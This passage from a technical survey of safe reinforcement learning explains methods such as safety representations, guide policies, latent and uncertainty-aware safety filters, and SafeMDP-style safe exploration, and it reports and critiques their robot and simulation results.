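The detector and the prior both override the agent's choices. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, instead give the policy extra information about danger and let it choose the action. After each episode, the agent labels every state it visited with the number of steps from there to an unsafe state. If it never reached one, the label is the safety horizon, which was 80 steps in the navigation tasks. A neural network, the steps-to-cost model, learns to predict the probability that a state's label falls in each four-step bin.

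Suppose a robot has passed through a doorway ten times. It hit a hazard within four steps three times, hit one after five to eight steps twice, and stayed safe the other five times. The network should output 0.3 for the first bin, 0.2 for the second and 0.5 for the last. The policy receives all twenty numbers along with its sensor readings.

Part of the aim is to keep the agent from being too cautious. In a small grid world with water around an island, an ordinary learner that had received heavy penalties early on gave low values to every square, safe or not, and ended up stepping back and forth near the start. When Mani and colleagues added the true distance to the water to its input, it could tell risky squares from safe ones and learned to reach the goal.

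The steps-to-cost model learns from stored recent episodes from several successive policies. This worked better than using only the current policy's episodes. Using a single number for the current policy's risk gave no improvement, probably because CPO, the algorithm used in the test, already estimates that number.

Without any transfer, adding the representation to CPO raised the final return on the Safety Gym task PointGoal from 6.3 to 11.6. The average cost during training fell only from 1.61 to 1.49 per hundred steps, still above the limit of 10 per episode, or 1 per hundred steps in an episode of the usual 1,000. On a harder task, PointButton, the return rose from 0.9 to 2.2 and the cost fell from 1.64 to 1.53. A simulated hand learning to turn a pen dropped it 4,797 times instead of 6,667.

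For the transfer experiment, Mani and colleagues trained the model on PointButton and moved it to PointGoal. In PointButton, a robot has to press the right buttons while avoiding hazards and moving objects, and pressing a wrong button also counts as a violation. In PointGoal, the robot only has to reach a target area without entering hazards. They changed the sensor format so both tasks had inputs of the same size.

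When the robot started with a new policy and kept the old model unchanged, it learned faster than with plain CPO and met the cost limit sooner. But it ended with a lower return than a robot whose model had learned on the goal task from the start. Mani and colleagues attribute this to the different distribution of unsafe states in the two tasks. When they fine-tuned the old model on the new task, the robot matched the final performance of the one whose model had learned from scratch and met the limit sooner. Fine-tuning was also best when they transferred the policy along with the model. They published the transfer results as curves, which show the order of the methods more clearly than the size of the gains.

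Fine-tuning, however, requires episodes in which the robot reaches the new task's hazards, so that the model can learn where they are. The frozen model needs no such data. It also worked when Mani and colleagues changed the cost limit, because it predicts the distance to harm rather than whether the agent will exceed the limit. Neither version can detect hazards beyond its 80-step horizon, so the start of a one-way track towards a cliff looks safe if the cliff is farther away than that.

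In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested the method on two real-world driving datasets. It raised the success rate and lowered the safety cost, but how well it worked depended on the learning algorithm and the dataset.

### A guide that has no task

A representation can help a policy detect danger, but the policy still has to learn how to avoid it. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) transfer safe behaviour instead. They first train a policy, the guide, in a laboratory or simulator where accidents are acceptable. The guide has a cost limit but no task. Its reward is the distance it moves at each step, so it learns to explore widely while staying within the limit.

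When the task is known, a new policy, the student, starts to learn it in the real setting. The student's reward includes a bonus for acting as the guide would:

$$r' = r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid s)$$

The weight $\beta$ is the student's Lagrange multiplier, so it falls once the student is safe. Suppose the guide would choose one action with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01. To be worth choosing, the second action must bring 3.9 more reward than the first when $\beta = 1$, but only 0.39 more when $\beta = 0.1$. The student therefore stays close to the guide at first and can deviate from it more as its own behaviour becomes safe.

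The guide can also take over from the student for the rest of each episode once the student first incurs a cost. This makes sense when the budget allows several minor violations, but it would not help at a cliff, because the guide would take over only after the student had fallen.

Yang and colleagues proved that the guide stays within the limit in the new task if the available actions are the same, the new limit is no stricter than the old one, and the costs do not depend on anything the guide cannot observe, such as the position of the goal. They tested the method in three Safety Gym environments with cost limits of 5, 8 and 25 per episode. Only this method and one other stayed within the limit throughout training, and the other relied on an expert already trained on the task. These results do not count the guide's own accidents.

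The guide has to have seen enough of the environment. A guide that only varied its actions as much as possible was also safe, but it explored less of the environment, and its student took longer to learn the task. The student also needs experience of its own. It never learned a policy that was both safe and good at the task when the guide collected all the data, but it broke the limit early on when it collected all the data itself. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) applies a similar scheme to lane changing and reports lower safety costs with competitive efficiency.

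### Why not just keep the safe policy?

Yang and colleagues tested the simpler approach of taking a policy that is already safe and continuing to train it on the new task. With two algorithms, they found this no safer than starting from scratch, and sometimes worse. SQRL also continues with its old policy, but its critic masks risky actions from the first step.

In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to fly a simulated quadcopter to different targets by imitating either a safe teacher, which avoided a fixed set of forbidden regions, or an unsafe one, which ignored them. On the targets used in training, the imitation errors were similar, at 0.61 for the safe teacher and 0.33 for the unsafe one. On new targets, the errors rose to 144.69 for the safe teacher and 24.81 for the unsafe one.

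One argument is that the right behaviour changes more sharply with the task when it also has to be safe. If two targets stand side by side behind a building, the direct routes to them are almost the same, but the safe route may go round the left of the building for one and round the right for the other. Slutzky and colleagues proved a version of this for linear systems under disturbances. They measured sensitivity to the task with the Lipschitz constant, which here is the largest change in the best controller per unit of change in the task. Under certain conditions, the constant with safety is at least some multiple of the constant without it. That multiple can be arbitrarily large, but in some cases it is below 1, and the theorem then does not show that safety makes the problem harder. In their simulations, the constant was consistently higher with safety.

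These networks learned the route and the hazards together, and only by imitation. The forbidden regions were the same for every target, so a separate detector for them would not have had to change. This favours learning hazards separately, although Slutzky and colleagues did not test that approach. Safe behaviour can still carry over in part to a new task. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), safety training on one agent task reduced the violation rate on another from 45.2 to 27.4 percent.

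### Safety first, goals afterwards

If a robot must avoid even one violation, the safety policy has to take over before one happens. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole and on a simulated drone. Both fail if they act at random or do nothing.

The safety policy is first trained in simulation from many different starting states. It receives a reward of 1 for every step in a safe region, such as the states where the pole is upright and nearly still, and 0 elsewhere. If it needs $T$ steps to reach the region and then stays there, its discounted total reward is $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$, so we can calculate $T$ from the critic's estimate of that total. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an estimate of 50 means the robot is about 69 steps from safety.

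The critics are distributional, meaning they estimate the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average. Suppose the robot always needs 40 steps to recover from one state, while from another it needs 20 steps 90% of the time and 220 steps the other 10%. Both states average 40 steps, but the worst 10% of outcomes average 40 steps for the first state and 220 for the second. The switching rule uses this worst-10% average. A second group of critics estimates how close the robot will come to failure.

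The robot then learns a separate policy for reaching goals at random positions. On the cart, the safety policy takes over when the estimated recovery time exceeds 70 steps and gives back control when it drops below 30. Over 500,000 training steps, the cart made at most 27 mistakes in any run, and some runs had none. The drone made at most 7 in a million steps. The cart reached about 70 percent of its goals, compared with 98 percent for a learner that ignored safety. This was partly because the safety policy kept the cart away from goals near the ends of the track. The drone reached almost as many goals as the unsafe learner.

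The number of mistakes depended heavily on the safety policy's earlier training. On the cart, one safety policy had no mistakes in three runs, while another had more than 25. All of the cart's mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken over. In a typical failure, the critics' estimates differed widely beforehand, which suggests that the critics had little data on those states. The goal policy had driven the cart into situations that rarely came up in the safety policy's training.

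Switching earlier prevents these mistakes but makes the robot more cautious everywhere. With both thresholds at 30 steps, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached few of its goals. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest continuing to train the safety policy while the robot learns its goals, which could let the policy recover from more states and so let the robot explore further. They also suggest using the critics' disagreement as an additional reason to switch, as Shithil and Liu later did with their critic's uncertainty.

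## What happens when the surroundings change?

The transfer experiments so far changed the agent's goal but kept its surroundings mostly the same. A robot may also encounter a slippery floor or an obstacle of an unfamiliar colour, or lose power in one leg. Its knowledge of hazards can then be wrong even though its task is the same. For example, Srinivasan and colleagues' safety proof holds only if the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent later encounters.

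### Why a network can be confidently wrong

A neural network produces an output for any input, whether or not the input resembles its training data. Suppose a safety critic has seen only red obstacles on a grey floor, and has learned to estimate risk from the share $r$ of the view ahead that is red:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(10r - 5)}}$$

If a red obstacle fills the view, $r$ is 1 and the estimated risk is 99.3 percent. For bare floor, $r$ is 0 and the estimate is 0.7 percent. A blue obstacle also has an $r$ of 0, so the critic's estimate for it is 0.7 percent too. The critic makes no mistakes on its training data, so more training on the same data would not correct this error.

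The information may also disappear before it reaches the critic. Many systems first run the camera image through an encoder, a network that compresses it into a shorter list of numbers called the latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. If a safe situation and an unsafe one have the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike.

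A change in dynamics (how actions lead to new states) causes errors even when the robot sees perfectly. A robot with worn brakes can still recognise a wall, but it underestimates how far away it must start to brake.

### Adapting the critic to new dynamics

*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains a safety critic to adjust quickly to changed dynamics. It assumes the operator has large logs of accidents from several environments with different dynamics and a small log from the new one. A critic trained on the pooled logs learns a compromise between the environments. For example, if a robot stops within 1 metre on a dry floor and 5 metres on ice, an estimate of 3 metres is wrong on both.

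MESA uses meta-learning, which trains a network to be easy to correct. Let $L_i(\psi)$ be the error of a critic with parameters $\psi$ on the log from environment $i$. The method looks for parameters that have a low error after one small correction for each environment:

$$\psi'_i = \psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi), \qquad \min_\psi \sum_i L_i(\psi'_i)$$

The first formula moves the parameters a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Only the error after this step counts, so the starting critic does not have to be right about any environment. In a new environment, the method uses the small log to correct the critic and trains a recovery policy. The robot then learns its task under Thananjeyan and colleagues' takeover rule.

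Luo and colleagues tested this on five simulated problems. In two navigation problems, they varied how the agent responded to commands. In a third, the critic trained on poles 0.4 to 0.8 units long, and the agent then had to balance a pole 1 unit long. The last two used a two-legged and a four-legged robot, each with one unpowered joint. The training logs for these came from robots with different unpowered joints.

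MESA reduced violations by up to half compared with the earlier methods while learning the task. Its advantage was largest for the legged robots. On the navigation problems, a critic trained on pooled logs did almost as well, probably because the safe routes hardly depended on the dynamics. MESA also had fewer violations than the pooled critic when the two-legged robot's joints kept 50 to 95 percent of their power, although the training logs contained only complete joint failures.

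However, the small log must itself contain violations from the new environment, so the method reduces accidents there only after some have already happened. The log had about 15 violations in 100 steps for the first navigation problem, 2,400 in 40,000 steps for the two-legged robot, and 11,200 for the four-legged one. Each step in violation counts separately, so a robot that stays on the ground after a fall adds many violations. A quarter of the two-legged robot's log worked nearly as well as all of it, but an eighth was not enough.

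Luo and colleagues also illustrated the method on a maze whose gaps had moved. Their risk maps show that the meta-learned critic adapted to the new gaps in fewer corrections than the pooled critic, but the researchers did not count collisions in this maze.

### Preparing for the worst in advance

Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023), in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prepared the agent for changes without later adaptation. Their method, AdvEx-RL, trains an adversary, a policy that earns reward for breaking the safety rules. The adversary's Q-function then serves as the safety critic, so its predictions assume that the agent will do as much damage as it can. A separate safety policy learns to act as differently as possible from the adversary and to move towards states that the critic rates as less dangerous. The safety policy takes over when the task policy proposes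 an action above the risk threshold.

Researchers compared AdvEx-RL with seven other methods, including SQRL and Recovery RL, on a maze and two navigation problems. After training, they changed conditions such as air resistance and noise, or replaced some of the agent's actions with random or deliberately harmful ones. All the methods did well under the original conditions, but most got much worse as the changes grew. With 10 times more variation in the dynamics, AdvEx-RL had an average safety score of over 75 percent, the highest of the eight methods.

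The score is the percentage of the maximum episode length that passes before a violation, so an agent that crashed three quarters of the way through every episode would score 75 percent. The result shows that AdvEx-RL's agents survived longer than the others, but not how many of their episodes ended without a crash. The adversary learns by causing accidents, so it has to train in a simulator or another setting where accidents are acceptable.

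Adaptation is easier if the agent can measure what has changed. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) describes a safety filter for a vehicle on a track, which takes the shape of the nearby track and the tyres' grip as inputs. The vehicle left its corridor on every trial without a filter but never with this one, even on 11 tracks that were absent from training, and it drove almost as fast as with a filter built for the specific track. The filter also prevented every violation when the grip varied, while a filter that assumed a standard grip did not. But it received the true grip each time, and the grip stayed within the range it was designed for.

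### Latent safety filters

Some hazards are easy to see but hard to describe with measurements. A camera shows whether sweets have spilled from a bag, but nobody has a simple formula for how a soft bag and its contents move. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) proposed latent safety filters for such cases. The later filter from Nakamura's group, which replaced an unsafe action with the closest acceptable one, builds on this work.

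The method first trains a world model on recorded images and actions. An encoder compresses each image into a latent state $z$, and a second network predicts the next latent state $z'$ after an action. A classifier then learns from labelled images which latent states show a failure. Its output $\ell(z)$ is positive for safe states and negative for failures.

The last step is reachability analysis, which finds the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. It computes a value for each latent state:

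$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

Suppose $\ell$ is 1 while all the sweets are in the bag and −1 once some have spilled. The robot has just yanked up the closed end of the bag, but the sweets are still inside, so $\ell$ is 1. If every available action now leads to a spill, the best next value is −1, so $V$ is −1. Hans and colleagues used a similar calculation for their turbine, but here the agent learns the values inside the world model, without causing further accidents. During the task, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and hands control to a safety policy if the predicted value is too low.

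In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect the fallen blocks until step 28. Over 50 trials, the arm toppled a block in 36 percent without a filter and 20 percent with the latent filter. With an SQRL-style critic using the same world model, it toppled a block in 28 percent at one threshold and 22 percent at a stricter one, but at the stricter threshold it left 70 percent of its trials unfinished. The arm finished every trial with the latent filter.

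### The sweet-bag test

Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings of a real robot arm with an open red bag of Skittles. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag safely, and in 150 it spilled sweets. They then tested the filter with a policy that had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag to lift the bag by its closed end. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 with it. In 3 of those 4, it spilled only one sweet.

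To test the filter in unfamiliar conditions, the researchers replayed a recorded motion known to cause a spill. The filter prevented the spill with a green bag, a purple bag and a black cloth on the table, although it had seen only red bags on bare wood. But it failed to prevent spills with M&M's bags, which are stiffer and feel more like paper. With the classic M&M's bag, it began to intervene before the spill but could not stop it.

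Nakamura and colleagues think the successes came from the encoder, which had already learned from many other images and so could recognise a green bag as the same sort of thing as a red one. The network that predicts motion had learned only from Skittles bags, so it had no basis for predicting how a stiffer bag would move. The test is small, with one recorded motion replayed in each condition, but it distinguishes a change in appearance, where a pre-trained encoder can help, from a change in behaviour, where it can do little.

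A filter becomes too permissive when its training data leaves out a hazard, but too cautious when the data leaves out an escape route. In another experiment, Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model for a simulated car on recordings that contained no right turns. The filter then marked places as hopeless if the car could escape only by turning right.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

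A world model can make plausible but wrong predictions about situations missing from its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had never entered a certain forbidden region. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove into the region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. The model had learned to produce only familiar scenes, so it produced one even for this unfamiliar situation. A safety filter that relies on this prediction will classify driving into the region as safe.

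For this reason, checking whether the predicted state looks familiar is not enough. Their filter, UNISafe, checks whether the combination of state and action is familiar. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. Each network predicts a bell curve, whose width represents chance in the environment. The uncertainty $u$ is the entropy $H$ (a measure of spread) of the average of these curves, minus the average entropy of the separate curves:

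$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

Suppose two networks' predictions of a single number are 4 units apart. If each curve has a standard deviation of 1, the curves barely overlap and $u$ is 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If each has a standard deviation of 4, the same gap gives a $u$ of only 0.12, because both networks predict that the outcome will vary widely by chance.

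UNISafe then counts a step as a failure if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\tilde\ell = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\right\}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The reachability analysis replaces $\ell$ with $\tilde\ell$, so the robot learns to avoid states that would force it into unfamiliar territory, just as it avoids states that lead to a spill.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold using a statistical method called conformal prediction. For one task, they took 100 recorded runs held out from training and scored each by the 95th percentile of its uncertainties. They set the threshold at the 96th smallest score, so a new run of the same kind has at least a 95 percent chance of scoring no higher. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will recognise an unfamiliar danger.

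### What the extra caution costs

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. A diffusion policy, which learns to imitate demonstrations, controlled the arm. In a harder version, the blocks also varied in size, weight and friction. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Success (hard) | Failure (hard) | Unfinished (hard) |
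|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 44 | 4 | 17 | 58 | 25 |
| Ordinary latent filter | 42 | 51 | 7 | 18 | 62 | 20 |
| UNISafe | 57 | 15 | 28 | 38 | 31 | 31 |

The ordinary latent filter made matters worse for the diffusion policy, probably because the world model had been trained on a different policy's runs. When that other policy was in control, the filter reduced failures from 41 to 30 percent. The diffusion policy took the arm into situations that the model predicted less accurately. Without a filter, the model's average error was 90 on the diffusion policy's runs, compared with 59 on the other policy's. The ordinary filter therefore relied on worse predictions when it overrode the diffusion policy.

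In the standard test, UNISafe prevented 29 failures per 100 runs compared with no filter. Successes rose by only 5 per 100, while runs in which the arm did no harm but didn't finish its task rose by 24. This is a good trade if a failure would break something expensive, but a poor one if the robot only has to pick up a fallen block and try again.

The choice of uncertainty measure affects how many runs go unfinished. With the other policy, UNISafe failed in 20 percent of runs and left 8 percent unfinished. A version whose uncertainty measure did not separate lack of knowledge from chance failed slightly less often, in 18 percent of runs, but left 28 percent unfinished.

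Seo and colleagues also tested how much the extra caution matters as the training data include more random drives. A simulated car had to avoid an obstacle, and the world model learned from 1,000 safe drives and a varying number of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. With no random drives, the ordinary filter was no better than chance at telling safe states from unsafe ones, with a balanced accuracy of 50 percent, while UNISafe reached 84 percent. With 50 random drives, the ordinary filter reached 84 percent and UNISafe 93 percent. With 500, both reached 97 percent. Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous thus substitutes for examples of failure and brings little benefit once there are enough of them.

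Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that played Jenga by replaying 50 motions that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 82 percent of the replays with the ordinary filter and 8 percent with UNISafe. The world model's training data included 90 failures, and the blocks always started in the same arrangement. They acknowledge that the model could not reliably filter actions for a different arrangement, though it could detect that such an arrangement was unfamiliar.

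If even the safety policy's own action is too uncertain, Seo and colleagues' system stops the robot and waits for a person. It kept working when they changed the colour of the target block, but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training data. Stopping is reasonable for an arm beside a tower of blocks, but a drone or a moving car would need a different response. Low uncertainty doesn't prove safety, since all the networks can make the same wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty to decide which data to collect next.

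### New rules, new words and new bodies

The filters above guard against one kind of failure, which the designers choose before training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a person set the constraint during use by giving the robot a picture of what it must avoid. The filter compares the latent states of the scene and the picture, and treats the scene as a failure if they are too similar. During training, the constraints are images drawn at random from the world model's data.

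The world model's similarity measure predicted danger poorly. In a simulated driving test, a filter that used it had a balanced accuracy of 76 percent. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained an extra network to measure similarity by the features that matter for safety, such as an object's position, which raised balanced accuracy to 94 percent. A filter built for a single fixed constraint reached 97 percent.

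In a test on a real robot arm, a person steered the arm to sweep small objects across a table, and a picture marked the region the objects must not enter. In replays of 30 such motions, the objects violated the minimum distance from this region less than 2 percent of the time. The filter also detected a forbidden region that lay between two others, which three separate single-constraint filters all missed. The choice of region was new, but the table, objects and robot were familiar, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that the constraint picture resembles something in the world model's training data.

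In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) replaced the picture with an instruction such as "avoid the milk box". In a simulated task, a robot arm had to place a block in a goal area without hitting the objects named in the instruction. Using camera images, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76 to 46 percent, but the success rate fell from 100 to 40 percent. In a table-wiping task, collisions fell only from 84 to 72 percent, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62 to 6 percent.

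A further test checked whether the filter followed the instruction or avoided every object. The controller drove the arm towards either the object named in the instruction or one that the instruction did not mention. With objects from training, the arm hit the named object in 26 percent of runs and touched the other in 74 percent, so the filter clearly distinguished them. With unseen objects, such as a moka pot, the figures were 52 and 60 percent, so the filter distinguished them much less.

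The filter handled new colours better in a task where the arm had to stack blocks in a given order. With three blocks, it picked them in the right order in 82 percent of runs, about the same as before the colours changed. With four, the figure fell from 64 to 44 percent.

"New" in these tests means an unseen object, colour or shape within a familiar type of rule. The pre-trained network that processes the images and words had probably seen similar objects before. The filter also learned from exact distances from the simulator. Tabbara and colleagues considered using vision-language models (networks that answer questions about images) to label failures instead, but the most accurate of the eleven they tested detected only 56 percent of failures.

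The same three researchers studied new robots in *CrossSafe* (2026). A command to move the hand to a certain point may be safe for one robot but swing another's elbow into an obstacle, because their arms have different lengths and joints. Their filter receives a description of the robot's body along with the camera images. It represents each moving part of the arm separately, with its position and speed, and relates each part to the objects around it. Its safety policy controls the joints directly instead of the hand.

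They trained the filter on four of five simulated two-armed robots and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each robot once. The filter reduced collisions on the unseen robot without further training, and it did better on unseen robots after training on four bodies than after training on one. The body was new, but the filter received an accurate description of it, and the five tasks and the kind of hazard, a collision, were the same as in training. A robot with a worn joint that its description does not mention would be a different test, closer to the one Luo and colleagues used for their legged robots.

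## How can an agent widen the region it knows to be safe?

In most of the methods so far, the agent learns about danger from accidents, whether real, simulated or staged. An agent can do without planned accidents if it starts in a small region that its designers know to be safe and extends that region by measurement. It needs a quantity that it can measure from safe ground, such as the slope of a hillside or the temperature of a motor. The quantity must change gradually on the way to danger, because a signal that appears only during a crash comes too late.

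### Safe places with no way back

A place can be harmless in itself but impossible to leave. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this to skiing down into a valley that has no lift. In their grid experiments, each square had a height from 1 to 5, and the agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. An agent that dropped into a deep pit with a flat floor would be unharmed, but it couldn't get out to explore the rest of the grid.

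This is why their definition of safety requires a return policy that is likely to bring the agent home, not just the existence of a way back. Suppose the way home from a place is equally likely to be up or left, and the agent cannot reverse a wrong turn. The agent has to guess, so any return policy succeeds only half the time, and going there is unsafe if the operator requires a higher chance of return.

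Requiring an agent to keep a good chance of getting home can help it learn more. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres of Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Without the requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater and reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units. With a required 98 percent chance of getting home, the reduction was 7,680 units, and with 70 percent it was 35,975. Safe exploration was impossible when the required chance was 100 percent.

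### Measuring outwards

SafeMDP, the algorithm introduced in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), checks separately whether a state is safe and whether the agent can get back from it. It assumes that the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. A state is safe if its safety value is at least a threshold $h$, and the agent can take noisy measurements of this value in the states it visits.

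A Gaussian process turns these measurements into an estimate with error bars for every state, including those the agent has not visited. It treats nearby states as similar, so the error bars are narrow close to a measurement and widen with distance. Suppose the estimate is 0 everywhere at first, with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent then measures a safety of exactly 1 at one point. With a common type of Gaussian process and a length scale of 2 metres, the estimate one metre away becomes 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.47. Four metres away it is 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the agent has learned almost nothing about that spot.

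SafeMDP combines the error bars with a limit on how fast safety can change. This limit is a Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest possible change per unit of distance. If $l(s')$ is the lower end of the error bar at a state $s'$ in the safe region, the algorithm certifies every state $s$ for which

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h,$$

where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two states. Suppose safety at one point is at least 0.6, the threshold is 0.2, and safety changes by at most 0.2 per metre. Two metres away, safety can't be lower than $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so everything within 2 metres is certified.

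The agent can then walk to the edge of the certified region and measure again. Suppose safety actually falls by 0.1 per metre, so danger begins 4 metres from the starting point, and ignore measurement error. At 2 metres the agent measures 0.4, which certifies one more metre, and at 3 metres it measures 0.3, which certifies another half metre. Each extension is half as long as the last, so the region approaches the boundary but never crosses it. SafeMDP stops once its error bars are narrower than a chosen accuracy $\epsilon$.

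A certified state joins the region only if the agent can reach it in one step from the current region and can return through certified states. To find the states with a way back, the algorithm starts with the current region, adds every certified state from which some action leads into it, and repeats with the enlarged set. A hollow with a gentle floor and steep sides stays out of the region because the agent could enter it but not leave.

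To decide where to measure next, the algorithm finds expanders. A state in the known safe region is an expander if a measurement at the top of its error bar would certify at least one more state as safe. The algorithm picks the expander with the widest error bar and sends the agent there by the shortest safe path.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after finitely many measurements, has found every state that an algorithm could safely certify from the same start at accuracy $\epsilon$. Those states don't include safe ground that the agent could reach only by crossing unsafe ground, so the agent never explores it.

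### The crater test

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a digital map of Mars, 120 metres by 70, with a hill too steep for a rover to climb and a crater it could not leave. The rover could manage slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety threshold at 25. SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move.

They then removed parts of the method. Without the check for a way back, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety threshold, it drove across the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe move. A rover that moved at random did the same. Without expanders, the rover using the method stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of measurements.

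The error bars in this test were much narrower than the theorem requires. They extend $\sqrt{\beta}$ standard deviations either side of the estimate, and the theorem sets

$$\beta = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $t$ counts the measurements, $B$ limits how rough the safety function can be and $\gamma_t$ is the most that $t$ measurements could reveal about it. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma_t = 1$, the very first error bar would extend more than 170 standard deviations in each direction, and the rover would hardly move. Turchetta and colleagues used $\beta = 2$, or about 1.4 standard deviations. They also tuned the Gaussian process for the task and certified states from its error bars alone, using the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. The test shows that each part of the algorithm matters, but it does not test the guarantee.

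SafeMDP also assumes that every move has only one possible outcome. A return path one square wide is unsafe if the rover may skid off it. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to moves with random outcomes. The agent must be able to reach a state and return from it without leaving the safe states, despite the randomness. It needs to know the probability of each outcome in advance.

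### Cheaper error bars

A Gaussian process becomes slow as data accumulate, because the computing time for an update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a local average in an algorithm called CoLSAFE-MDP. In the version tested, the estimate for a state is the plain average of all measurements within a distance $\lambda$. The program stores a running total and a count for each state, and a new measurement changes only the entries nearby, so an update takes the same time however long the agent has been exploring.

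After $n$ measurements near a state, the error bar extends on either side by

$$L\lambda + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{1+n}}{n}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+n}\right)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $|S|$ is the number of states and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The first term is there because the true values at neighbouring states can differ by up to $L\lambda$. The second term comes from noise and shrinks as measurements accumulate. With the paper's settings for a grid of 400 squares, the error bar extends 0.33 either side after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never gets below 0.08.

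CoLSAFE-MDP keeps two sets of states, and a state must pass the tests for reaching and returning to belong to either. The pessimistic set contains the states that are safe even if every value lies at the bottom of its error bar, and the agent moves only within this set. The optimistic set contains the states that would be safe if every value lay at the top. An expander is a state in the pessimistic set with an action that leads to a state found only in the optimistic set. The agent measures at the expander with the widest error bar. Once all the error bars in the pessimistic set are narrow enough, the agent stops exploring and maximises its reward within that set.

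Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. On a map of Martian terrain, exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time with CoLSAFE-MDP and 10.73 with the earlier method. CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations in either phase, while the earlier method had one. They also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for the earlier method. But the map is described as a 40-by-40 grid, which has only 1,600 squares, so this comparison is hard to interpret. The difference in speed is more convincing because it follows from the design.

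The drawback is that the agent needs more measurements. In the worst case, it may have to measure every state separately. To reduce the error bars to 0.10 on the grid of 400 squares, it could then need 100 measurements per square, each after a trip of up to 38 moves, or about 1.5 million moves in total. The real number should be much lower, since each measurement also gives information about the neighbouring squares.

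### Learning where actions lead

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) addresses the opposite case, where the agent knows which states are forbidden but not exactly where its actions lead. Its method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), starts from an uncertain model that gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. This set must include the real next state.

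A feasible zone is a set of such pairs within which the agent can stay out of forbidden states forever. For every pair in the zone, each possible next state must be permitted and must offer another action in the zone. SEE alternates between two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Try the pairs in that zone and use the results to shorten the model's lists as far as possible.

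When the agent tries a state-action pair inside the zone, the list of possible outcomes for that pair shrinks to the one it observed. For pairs outside the zone, SEE relies on similar pairs having similar outcomes. Suppose one pair takes a robot to position 4, and the model lists positions 2 to 8 as possible outcomes of a second pair one unit away. If outcomes differ by at most 1.5 per unit of distance between pairs, the second pair must lead to position 3, 4 or 5. If position 7 is forbidden, the second pair was outside the zone because its list included 7, and it may now be able to join.

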